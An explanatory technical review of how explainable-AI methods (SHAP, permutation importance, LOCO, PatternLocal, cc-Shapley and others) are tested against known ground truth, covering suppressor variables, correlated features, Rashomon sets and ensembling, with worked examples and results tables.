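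In another respect, the test may have been too hard. A rule could appear in a model's answers only if the model followed its instructions, and some models seem to have followed them weakly. The study measures the link between a topic score and an output score with distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and can detect curved relationships. The correlation between interdisciplinarity and reading difficulty was 0.85 for one model and only 0.06 for another. If a model barely changed its language, an extraction method that found no rule described the model's behaviour correctly, even though it missed the instruction. Data staining would have excluded such a case because it requires 90% agreement.

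The choice of planted rule can also decide which explainer looks best. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested local explanations of language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Some planted rules applied when either of two cues was present, and others only when both were. If a model is almost certain and either cue is sufficient, removing one hardly changes the probability. In Delaunay's illustration, the probability falls from 0.989 to 0.943, while the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall much more clearly, from 4.5 to 2.8. Running KernelSHAP on the log-odds recovered "either" rules more reliably when probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but did worse on "both" rules. The conjunctive rules in the RuleSHAP study are all "both" rules, so a similar benchmark that also included "either" rules might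 favour a different method.

The same study also applied RuleSHAP to the models' ordinary answers, with no planted rules. The researcher found, for instance, that GPT-4o writes longer and more readable text about common topics. For the smaller Llama, the researcher extracted rules from some topics and checked them on others, and the effects had the same direction for 97% of the new topics on average. This is good evidence that the patterns are stable, but it doesn't show that the rules use the right dimensions, because there was no planted rule to compare them with.

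A follow-up experiment used one of these rules, which covered 173 topics that were conceptually dense, uncommon and negative. The researcher told the smaller Llama to write objectively about these topics, and the average subjectivity score fell from 0.53 to 0.15. The experiment shows that the rule can select answers worth changing. But an instruction to be objective would probably reduce subjectivity on other topics too, so the experiment doesn't show whether those three properties caused the subjective language. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* recommends treating extracted rules as "audit hypotheses" and testing them with targeted changes to the topics.

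### Thousands of rules and one auditor

Testing every hypothesis would take an auditor a long time. Over the five models, RuleFit produced 8,857 rules and RuleSHAP produced 7,757, which is still about 1,550 per model. The 12% reduction makes little practical difference, so the order of the rules matters more than how many there are.

An auditor can sometimes reasonably stop after the first rule. In GPT-4o's list for answer length in the non-convex setting, for example, the top rule had a weight of about 2,006 and the next had 111. But the planted instruction to write several paragraphs was blunt, and learned behaviour may not stand out so clearly. Extending the cut-off from the first rule to the first ten raised RuleSHAP's average MRR only from 0.57 to 0.63, although this is partly because MRR gives little credit to later ranks. An auditor who read the top ten rules for all seven output scores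 would have 70 rules to check for each model.

The benchmark also doesn't count false discoveries. An extracted rule that is neither a planted rule nor a close variant of one may describe real model behavior or a chance pattern, and researchers have no reference for telling which. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) builds such a reference for a related problem, testing whether language models treat people with two marginalized identities differently from what the separate identities would predict. Audits commonly flag a pair of identities if its effect is larger than that of either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add up, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the baseline, so these audits flag the pair even though the identities don't interact.

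To measure how often this happens, Rahul and colleagues took real answers from language models about fictional people, kept the effect of each identity and removed every interaction, so any flagged pair was a false positive. They made 150 datasets, each with 738 pairs to test. The common criterion, with its usual significance test, flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset. Their method, which compares each pair with the sum of the separate effects, flagged 0.09. When they planted interactions of known size, their method recovered 84%, while the common criterion recovered 32% even with a corrected significance test.

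Because these datasets start from real answers, they keep much of the structure that fully invented rules lack. When the researchers rounded the answers to whole numbers, as in an ordinary questionnaire, the rounding created small interactions, a problem that cleaner data would have hidden. Their method then produced at least one false positive in 20% of the datasets, and the published alternatives did so in at least 73%.

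## When the truth about the data and the truth about the model conflict

Tests with known models are easiest to interpret when the data follow the same rule as the model, because one reference answer then serves for both. Some datasets make a shared answer impossible. The best possible model may need a feature that has no association with the outcome, and an explanation that scores this feature highly is right about the model but misleading about the data.

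### A perfect model that needs an irrelevant feature

Suppose that Z and D are independent standard normal variables and that the outcome is Z. The analyst has two features, x₁ = Z + D and x₂ = D. For example, x₁ could be a sensor reading that mixes a signal with interference, and x₂ a reading from a second sensor that detects only the interference. The model x₁ − x₂ removes the interference and predicts the outcome perfectly. But x₂ is independent of the outcome, so it is useless for prediction on its own.

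Features like x₂ are suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and baseline blood pressure depends on age. A model may then use age to correct for the baseline, although age alone doesn't help predict the disease.

In the sensor example, the best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, which explains half of the outcome's variance. The second feature explains none of it alone, and the two together explain all of it. The scores below follow from these numbers and the model's formula.

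| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal importance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional importance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley importance | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Marginal SAGE | 1 | 0 |
| Global SHAP, interventional | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Global SHAP, observational | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Effect curves conflict in the same way. The partial dependence on x₂ falls by 1 per unit increase in x₂, while the average outcome is 0 at every value of x₂.

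Marginal SAGE gives x₂ a value of zero because, for an ideal linear model, a feature's value is its coefficient times its covariance with the outcome. It gave the earlier suppressor zero for the same reason. That zero was counted as a failure, but it is correct if importance means association with the outcome.

The choice of reference can greatly change a ranking. We can see this by adding a third feature, x₃ = Z + E, where E is new, independent noise with variance 1. The perfect model ignores x₃, so the permutation importances are 4, 2 and 0. The marginal importances are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the rank correlation between the two lists is zero.

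### The case for giving it no importance

Haufe and colleagues require a method to give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome, which they call the statistical association property. The method doesn't have to give importance to every associated feature, so one that gave every feature zero would also meet the requirement. They list permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP among the methods that give importance to suppressors.

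They argue that the main uses of explanations all depend on the property. A radiologist who sees a high score on tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a good model that uses the tissue only to remove noise. A scientist looking for new associations would follow up features that have none. Someone who wants to change the outcome might act on a suppressor, which would change the model's prediction but not the outcome.

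Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may give weight to a protected attribute, such as race or sex, only to remove its influence from other features. Suppose that x₂ in the sensor example is a protected attribute. The model's predictions are independent of it. An auditor who wants to prevent dependence on the attribute might see its permutation importance of 2 and have it removed. The best remaining model would then be x₁/2, whose predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with the attribute.

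Their claim that a linear model can give a suppressor an arbitrarily high weight depends on the suppressor's scale. The weight becomes large when the suppressor's recorded values have a small spread. In their two-feature example, once both features are standardized, the suppressor's weight is always smaller than the informative feature's.

Nobody knows how often suppressors seriously distort real explanations. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread. An earlier benchmark paper, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), concedes that their practical effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. It recommends simulations designed to resemble the application.

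### The case for reporting it

The reply is that the model uses x₂, so an explanation of the model should include it. Suppose the second sensor breaks and returns unrelated noise with the same variance. The model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 2, twice the error of always predicting the average. The permutation importance of x₂ equals this rise. An engineer who saw only the marginal importance of zero might have decided the sensor didn't need maintenance.

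Haufe and colleagues question what "using a feature" means when the model's output is independent of that feature. The answer depends on whether the interference D changes or only the recorded value of x₂ does. A record with Z = 1 and D = 2 has x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and a prediction of 1. If D rises to 5, both readings rise by 3 and the prediction is still 1. If only the recorded value of x₂ rises to 5, the prediction falls to −2. Permutation importance and partial dependence measure the effect of changing a feature's recorded value alone.

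Interactions are also a problem for the statistical association property. Taken literally, it requires x₁ and x₂ in the earlier XOR example to have zero importance, although together they determine the outcome. Marginal and conditional importance can't distinguish an XOR feature from a suppressor, because both have zero marginal importance and positive conditional importance.

A benchmark should therefore reward explanations that correctly answer the question it is supposed to test. If the question is which features are associated with the outcome, the correct scores are 0.5 and 0. If the question is how much the model's accuracy depends on each recorded value, the correct scores are 4 and 2, and marking the 2 as a false positive would be a mistake. Publishing both sets of reference scores would let readers see which claim an explanation supports.

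### Loans, genes and two kinds of Shapley value

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Hugh Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about two versions of SHAP, which differ in the same way as marginal and conditional SAGE. Interventional SHAP ignores the dependence between known and unknown features. Observational SHAP accounts for it, so it can credit a feature for its correlation with others.

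Chen and colleagues compared interventional and observational SHAP using health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, and interventional SHAP gave it zero importance. Observational SHAP gave it some importance because it is correlated with features in the model. They suggest that observational SHAP could help to detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers had removed.

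Critics of the observational version object to this behaviour. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that this version can produce counterintuitive attributions and is highly sensitive to sparse data. Like conditional SAGE, it is also harder to compute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an ongoing debate about when to use each version.

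Chen and colleagues compared the two versions in two applications. In the first, an applicant has been refused a loan, and the goal is to explain the bank's model. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced the values of up to ten features with the features' averages, in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

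The result of this test was nearly certain in advance, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model lowers the log-odds by exactly the feature's interventional Shapley value, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). The test confirms that interventional SHAP describes the model, but it doesn't show that following the advice would make an applicant less likely to default.

The second application is biological discovery, where the model matters less than the process that generated the data. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and ranked the genes globally by average absolute Shapley value. The observational ranking included more of the 40 genes at every position in the list.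 Fitting an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, also spread the credit among them without changing the explanation method.

The gene experiment supports observational SHAP for finding useful proxies, but it doesn't test suppressors, because an ideal model would give no weight to the 960 genes that don't determine the simulated response. In the sensor example, observational SHAP gives the suppressor x₂ a global score of 0.28. An explanation can therefore be "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense and still lack the statistical association property.

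### XAI-TRIS: shapes on noisy backgrounds

Most controlled tests of suppressors use local explanation methods that score every pixel in an image. Because these methods are local and many use the network's internals, the results apply only partly to global, model-agnostic summaries.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) is a benchmark whose datasets each have 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, in which T-shaped and L-shaped figures determine the class. The first of its four tasks adds the figures to the background in fixed positions, the second multiplies them with it, and the third moves and rotates them. In the fourth, the class is an XOR of the two figures' signs. The ground truth comes from the data and consists of the pixels in the figures.

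The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so a model can use a pixel beside a figure as a suppressor, to subtract noise from a pixel inside the figure.

The researchers trained linear models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, and required at least 80% accuracy. They tested 16 explanation methods using three scores. One score is the share of total importance that falls on the figures. This score doesn't penalize an explanation for leaving out part of a figure, because a model may need only some of its pixels.

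Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases. On the moving-figure and XOR tasks with these backgrounds, a simple edge detector that ignores the model beat nearly all the explanation methods. No method was best in every case, and models with similar accuracy could have very different explanations.

The models' accuracy suggests that they exploited the shared noise. On the fixed-position task, the linear model was 89.7% accurate with independent noise and 100% accurate with smoothed noise, even though the figures were fainter in the smoothed images. Differences in faintness also make the explanation scores harder to compare. On the multiplication task, the figures had a weight of 0.64 with independent noise and 0.04 with smoothed noise. Only the XOR task used the same weight for both types of noise.

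The XOR task also does not fit the strict association property, because no single pixel is associated with the class. Under that property, no pixel could be important. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting pixels that are associated with the class by construction.

### Whitening the data

If correlated features cause the problem, removing the correlations before training might solve it. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this on a smaller version of XAI-TRIS, with 10,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels per dataset. Four are whitening methods, which replace the original features with combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The fifth, partial regression, only approximates this by replacing each feature with the part that the other features can't predict.

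Three forms of whitening raised the scores on smoothed backgrounds, averaged over all tasks and 16 explanation methods, almost to the level for independent noise. Partial regression and Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order, helped less. The benefit varied between explanation methods and types of model.

However, the researchers conclude from their theoretical analysis that whitening gives no fundamental protection against suppressors. They derived the best linear model after each transformation for a two-feature problem like the sensor example. Only partial regression gave the suppressor zero weight, and they note that this doesn't extend to more features.

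Even when partial regression succeeds in giving x₂ zero weight, as in the sensor example, that zero no longer describes the original x₂. The method turns x₁ into x₁ − x₂ = Z and x₂ into (D − Z)/2. The best model needs only the first of these, so the second gets zero weight, although it now contains part of the signal and has a correlation of −0.71 with the outcome. The study also trained new models on the whitened data, which an auditor of an existing model can't do.

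### Watermarks that attract attention

In a well-known earlier case, an explanation method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers took this as evidence that the model relied on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that interpretation in *Feature salience*, using 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each of three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

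Networks trained with informative watermarks relied on them. Their area under the curve fell from 92.3 on test pictures with informative watermarks to 79.0 on pictures with uninformative ones. Networks trained with uninformative watermarks scored about 89 on every test set.

The explanations barely reflected this difference. Across five explanation methods, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45–67% of the variation in how much importance the watermarked area received. Whether the network had learned from informative or uninformative watermarks explained only 2–3%. The area got about twice the average importance per pixel when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent.

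A second experiment, which changed the brightness of pictures of animals and vehicles, had similar results for four of the five methods. Clark and colleagues conclude that the explanations mainly followed conspicuous properties of the test picture. They also reversed the colour scale, so that dark pixels had high numbers. This left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged, but three methods then mostly gave the watermark less importance than before instead of more. This is probably because some of these methods measure importance relative to an image of zeros, so pixels with high numbers can contribute more.

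The study had no ground truth from the model, since nobody knew how much each network relied on the watermark in each picture. The explanations gave watermarks the most importance for networks trained without them, and some of this may have been correct. These networks' area under the curve fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when uninformative watermarks appeared in the test pictures, so the watermarks affected their predictions. The comparison between the other two groups is stronger evidence against the explanations, because only one of those groups lost 13 points when the watermark stopped being informative.

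### What carries over to global summaries

The suppressor problem applies fully to global explanations. Permutation importance, LOCO, conditional SAGE and global SHAP all give x₂ a positive score in the sensor example, which involves no images or neural networks. Averaging local explanations doesn't remove the problem. Clark and colleagues averaged the absolute pixel scores over all correctly classified XAI-TRIS images, and the resulting global maps were noisier when the image backgrounds were smoothed.

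The watermark result probably doesn't carry over to tables in the same form, because tables have no edges or bright regions. Permutation importance and global SHAP measured from the average prediction both stay the same if the analyst reverses a feature's scale and rewrites the model to match. A method that measures from a fixed value such as zero could still have the problem, because zero may be typical for one feature and extreme for another.

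Clark and colleagues point out that artificial lesions and other conspicuous planted features can make explanation methods look better than they are. An effect planted in tabular data can likewise be much stronger than the effects an analyst hopes to find.

### PatternLocal

One proposed repair starts with linear models, where the analyst reports each feature's covariance with the model's output instead of its weight. In the sensor example, the weights are 1 and −1, while the covariances are 1 and 0. The suppressor's covariance is 0 because the model's output no longer contains any interference.

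*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this to nonlinear models with a three-step method called PatternLocal.

1. Fit a linear model to the complex model's predictions around one record, for example with LIME or KernelSHAP.
2. Take the real training records and give those near the chosen record more weight.
3. Using these weights, compute each feature's covariance with the linear model's output, and divide it by the variance of that output. A small added constant keeps the result stable.

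They illustrate it with the features x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the class depends on the sign of s₁s₂. The ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). At the record (1, 2, 0), its slopes are 2, 1 and −1, so a local linear explanation credits the suppressor x₃. Multiplying the slopes by the features' covariance matrix gives 2, 1 and 0, so x₃ gets no credit.

The published derivation uses covariances from the whole population, but the method uses covariances weighted towards nearby records, and these can be quite different. In the sensor example with a Gaussian weighting, a very wide neighbourhood gives the correct scores of 1 and 0. With a width of 1, equal to the standard deviation of the interference, the suppressor's score is half the size of the other feature's. With a very narrow neighbourhood, the scores are almost proportional to the original weights. A wider neighbourhood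 removes suppressors better but describes the area around the record less well.

Gjølbye and colleagues chose the width and the method's other settings by minimizing the distance between explanations and the ground truth on separate validation images. They tuned several competing methods the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair. However, an analyst with real data has no ground truth for tuning. On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the XOR and moving-figure tasks, except that edge detectors matched or beat it for moving figures on smoothed backgrounds.

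On brain scans with artificial lesions, PatternLocal's rank depended on which image regions counted toward the score. The score was the distance between the explanation and the lesions, so lower is better. When all regions counted, PatternLocal scored 0.166, worse than integrated gradients at 0.101. When only regions with importance above 0.9 counted, PatternLocal scored best at 0.102, followed by a method at 0.158.

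PatternLocal assumes that enough representative training records lie near the one being explained, and that each feature means the same thing in every record. The second assumption is reasonable for aligned medical scans but often fails for ordinary photographs. The covariance calculation also needs a good model. If a poor model for the sensor example outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, the covariances of x₁ and x₂ with its output are 2 and 1. The calculation then gives x₂ credit, although x₂ is unrelated to the outcome and the model doesn't use it.

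### Shapley values with causal context

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use causal knowledge instead. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes, who make up 15% of the total. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes. But for a patient with a glucose level of 135, the probability of diabetes is over 99% after 30 grams of carbohydrate and under 2% after 90 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective.

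The ordinary calculation adds feature Xⱼ to a set of observed features S and measures

E[Y | Xⱼ, S] − E[Y | S].

The causal version replaces this with

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

where do(S) means setting the features in S from outside instead of observing them. If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it no longer carries information about diabetes or breakfast. Learning about the breakfast then changes nothing, so C gets zero. Glucose still benefits from the information about breakfast, because a reading is more informative when the analyst knows what the patient ate.

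Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero credit if the causal graph contains no open path between it and the outcome. XOR features keep their credit under this rule because they cause the outcome, even though neither feature alone is associated with it. The paper's own example of such an interaction, the product of two features that are 0 or 1, doesn't quite fit, because each feature alone is associated with the product. The example works if the values are −1 and 1.

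The causal values no longer add up to the prediction. For the sensor record with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the ordinary observational values are 1.25 and −0.25, which add up to the prediction of 1, while the causal values are 1.25 and 0, which add up to 1.25. The causal values also describe the relationship between features and outcome rather than a particular model, so they can't replace an audit.

The method requires a known causal graph with no hidden common causes. It also requires fitting two models for every feature and every set of other features, so it quickly becomes impractical as features are added. It is unsuitable for raw images, where the same pixel can show different things in different pictures.

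Martin and Haufe tested the method on 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features, estimating each graph from the data. When one feature was mainly a common effect of another feature and the outcome, observing it often changed the other feature's importance greatly, while setting it from outside did not. The simulated data were linear with non-Gaussian noise, as the graph-finding algorithm assumes, so real data would be harder. In measurements of eight proteins, ordinary Shapley values for one protein, PKC, were mixed or negative, while the causal values kept the slightly positive association that PKC has with the outcome on its own. There is no reference answer for the proteins' importance, so this result shows that the two methods differ but not which one is correct.

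### Changing the score by changing the model

Even if everyone agrees on the ground truth, an explanation's score against it depends on the model as well as the explanation method. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, using chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined signs of disease. They trained a network to classify the X-rays and explained it with Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using the network's internals. They then continued training with an added penalty, which was either the squared distance between the explanation and the radiologists' outline or the distance between the explanation and everything outside the outline.

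The hit rate in the table is the share of images in which the explanation's highest point falls inside the outline.

| Finding | Network | Area under the curve | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Trained towards the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Trained away from it | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
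| | Trained towards the outline | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Trained away from it | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The explanation method was the same throughout and accuracy changed little, but the hit rate for the second finding ranged from 0 to 0.93. Someone who tested Grad-CAM on only one of these networks could have concluded that it was excellent or useless, depending on the network. A developer could also use the same training to make a model look as if it relied on the right evidence. The experiment can't show whether the training changed what the networks relied on or only what Grad-CAM displayed.

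Other combinations were harder to manipulate. Baniecki and colleagues repeated the procedure with three types of network and four other explanation methods. They measured how much the highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the outline. The difference in overlap between the two versions was close to zero for some pairs of network and method, and as large as 0.24 for others. Some of the altered networks also became much less accurate, which a routine check would reveal.

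These experiments used local explanations of images, but permutation importance has a similar weakness. When one feature is an exact copy of another, the data do not determine the importance score of either. If the copied feature is a protected attribute, a developer can reduce its score to zero by making the model use the copy instead, and nobody could detect the change by testing the model's accuracy on real records.

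## Refitting: what equally accurate models reveal

When two features are strongly correlated, even if they aren't exact copies, models with nearly the same accuracy can rely on them very differently. Suppose the outcome is y = x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The outcome's variance is then 3.98. The model 2x₁ has an error of x₂ − x₁, whose variance is 0.02, or about 0.5% of the outcome's variance. But the model doesn't use x₂, so permutation importance and global SHAP both give x₂ a score of zero, even though x₁ and x₂ have equal coefficients in the formula for y.

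### The Rashomon set

Many other models are about as accurate. Any model of the form (1 + c)x₁ + (1 − c)x₂ has a mean squared error of 0.02c², so it leaves at most 0.5% of the variance unexplained when c is between −1 and 1.

| c | Model | Variance missed | Permutation importance of x₁ | Permutation importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2x₂ | 0.5% | 0 | 7.96 |
| −0.5 | 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 0.13% | 0.51 | 4.49 |
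| 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2x₁ | 0.5% | 7.96 | 0 |

The Rashomon set contains every model whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. The true formula is in the set here, but an analyst who looks only at accuracy can't identify it, and an explanation of any one model describes only that model.

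More data can shrink the set of equally accurate models. If the outcome also contains noise with variance 1, the standard error of an estimate of c is about 1/√(0.02n) for n records. With 100 records, the standard error is 0.71, which is too large to distinguish 2x₁ reliably from x₁ + x₂. It falls to 0.07 with 10,000 records.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on their 81 simulated datasets. For each dataset, they took the ten best models from several families, all within 3% of one another in test accuracy, and ranked each model's features by global SHAP. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20. The gap was unusually large in the dataset they chose as an illustration, where one feature ranked 1st in one model and 11th of 20 in another.

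These ranges could be too wide, because the three-point tolerance may admit some models that really are less accurate than the best. With test sets of 1,000 records, the accuracy of a 90% accurate model has a standard error of about one percentage point. The ranges could also be too narrow, because they come from only ten models. A Rashomon set can contain tens of thousands, and a larger search might find more extreme rankings.

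### Agreement as a warning sign

An analyst with real data can't measure how well an explanation recovers the truth, but they can train ten models and see whether their explanations agree. Wang and colleagues tested two measures of agreement. Explanation agreement is the Spearman correlation between two models' importance rankings, averaged over all pairs of models. Prediction agreement is the share of records for which two models predict the same class, also averaged over pairs. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with recovery of the truth.

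| Explainer | Measure of agreement | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

When the models' SHAP rankings agreed, they were usually close to the true ranking. Agreement is a much weaker indicator of whether SHAP gets the direction of an effect right, and the two measures did about equally well on direction.

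Prediction agreement is probably such a poor guide to rankings because accurate models must agree on most records, whichever features they use. If two models of a two-class outcome are each 95% accurate, they agree on at least 90% of the records. In the example above, if the task is to predict whether y is positive, the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ give the same answer for 95.5% of records, although they have no feature in common.

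Low agreement between rankings is a reliable warning for a mathematical reason. If B rankings have an average pairwise Spearman correlation of r, their average correlation with the true ranking can be at most

√[(1 + (B − 1)r) / B].

For ten models, this limit is 0.74 when r is 0.5 and 0.53 when r is 0.2. There is no corresponding lower limit. Even when r is 1, and the ten rankings are therefore identical, they could all be wrong in the same way.

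Shared errors are easy to produce. Suppose the true formula is 2x₁, with the same 0.99 correlation between x₁ and x₂, and an analyst trains ten ridge regressions on ten large samples. Ridge regression penalizes large coefficients, so it tends to spread weight over similar features. If the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared coefficients, all ten models will have coefficients of about 1.04 and 0.86. The models leave less than 1% of the variance unexplained and agree almost perfectly, but their coefficients make x₂, which is not in the formula, look nearly as important as x₁. Suppressor variables can have a similar effect when the question is which features are associated with the outcome, since every near-perfect model must use them.

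In the simulations, correlation between features lowered recovery more than any other property of the data, but it had only a small effect on explanation agreement. This suggests that correlated features sometimes led all ten models to similar mistakes here too. Wang and colleagues write that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, and they recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods.

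### Averaging explanations or averaging models

An analyst with ten models could explain each one and average the scores, or average the models' predictions and explain the resulting combined model, called an ensemble. The two approaches can give very different scores. If the true formula is x₁ + x₂ and the analyst has the models 2x₁ and 2x₂, the ensemble is exactly x₁ + x₂. The table gives the scores for x₁, where LOCO uses the best possible reduced model.

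| Method | Correct score | Average of the two models' scores | Score from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 3.98 | 2 |
| LOCO | 0.0199 | −0.0001 | 0.0199 |

The ensemble is perfect here only because the two models err in opposite directions. If the true formula were 2x₁, adding the model 2x₂ would make the ensemble less accurate than the first model alone.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* makes the general argument for ensembles. A model's excess risk is the gap between its expected error and the lowest possible error. The error in a LOCO score is the excess risk of the model without the feature minus that of the full model, plus a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n. In the example, the difference in excess risk is 0 − 0.02. Averaging scores from several models does not change their average excess risk. Under squared error, an ensemble's excess risk is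 at most that average, and strictly lower if the models differ.

The paper also estimates the size of the gain. If the predictions of B models have a pairwise correlation of q, the LOCO error with an ensemble should be the error with averaged scores multiplied by

q + (1 − q)/B.

With ten models, the multiplier is 0.55 if q is 0.5 and 0.91 if q is 0.9, so ensembles help most when the models are diverse. However, the derivation is valid only if the full and reduced models have equal squared bias, so that the two terms cancel. If they differ, averaging more models does not remove the difference. In the earlier example, where the outcome is ZW, an ensemble of a thousand linear regressions would still give Z a LOCO score of zero instead of 0.36.

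The researchers tested the argument on three standard formulas with 20 features, using neural networks and decision trees. They varied the models by training on bootstrap samples or by changing the random choices made in training. With LOCO and SAGE, ensembles had lower error than averaged scores and better separated relevant features from irrelevant ones. Averaged scores sometimes varied less from sample to sample, but their larger bias outweighed this. The researchers estimated the reference scores from 100,000 simulated records instead of calculating them from the formulas, so the reference includes any error that remains at that sample size.

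Permutation importance barely improved. The paper's explanation is that the same model makes the predictions before and after shuffling, so its excess risk cancels. That holds when features are nearly independent, and the correlations in these three tests were at most 0.3. For the family of models above, with a correlation of ρ between the features, the permutation importance of x₁ is

2 + 2(1 + ρ)c + 2ρc².

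Averaging the scores of models with opposite values of c removes the middle term but not the last one, while an ensemble of those models removes both. The last term is zero for independent features but doubles the score when ρ = 0.99 and c = ±1. Ensembles may therefore improve permutation importance considerably when features are strongly correlated, but these experiments did not test that case.

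One test used real gene data from 572 breast cancer patients. The researchers kept ten genes that earlier studies had linked to the cancer's subtypes and made another 40 irrelevant by shuffling them across patients, so the reference was partly true by construction. With LOCO, ensembles of ten models ranked the ten genes higher than averaged scores did. But shuffling also removed any correlation between the 40 genes and the other ten, so the test has no irrelevant proxies, a common cause of errors in real data.

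They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. An ensemble of ten boosted-tree models explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. LOCO applied to the ensemble gave more importance to two proteins that regulate insulin-like growth factors. When the researchers averaged scores instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero. The result is biologically plausible, but the researchers had no reference answer to check it against. Because the ensemble explained eight percentage points more of the variance, part of the gain may also come from replacing weak models rather than from choosing among equally good ones.

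Wang and colleagues averaged explanations over their ten models and compared the result with an explanation of the most accurate model. The paper's main text reports that averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment, but the appendix reports that averaging significantly lowered it and that only LIME's strength alignment improved significantly. In both accounts, any gains were modest and serious failures remained.

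Their test doesn't directly contradict the case for ensembles. In interventional SHAP, the average of several models' signed Shapley values is exactly the Shapley value of their average output. Averaging SHAP values record by record, as the paper's main text describes, is therefore the same as explaining an ensemble, provided all the explanations use the same output scale. The two approaches differ if the analyst takes absolute values before averaging over models.

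### Rules for fifty networks at a time

Researchers can also use refitting to test whether an explanation method works equally well on many similar models. *CFIRE* tests a method that builds global rules from local explanations in this way. The method uses SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients to find which features matter for each record, then finds sets of features that are often important together. For each set, it draws boxes around records with the same predicted class. A box is a rule such as "donated in the last four months and gave more than 1,250 cubic centimetres of blood in total". The method then picks a few boxes that together cover each class.

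The researchers trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets, and accuracy varied very little within each dataset. They compared CFIRE with Anchors, which finds a precise rule around one record at a time and then selects some of these rules to describe the whole model. They ran Anchors both with CFIRE's limit on the number of rules and with no limit. The table gives the average F₁ score over 50 networks, with its standard deviation.

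| Dataset | CFIRE | Anchors, same number of rules | Anchors, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.26 | 0.90 ± 0.02 |
| Home equity loans | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 0.56 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |
| Spam emails | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |
| Wine | 0.66 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.04 |

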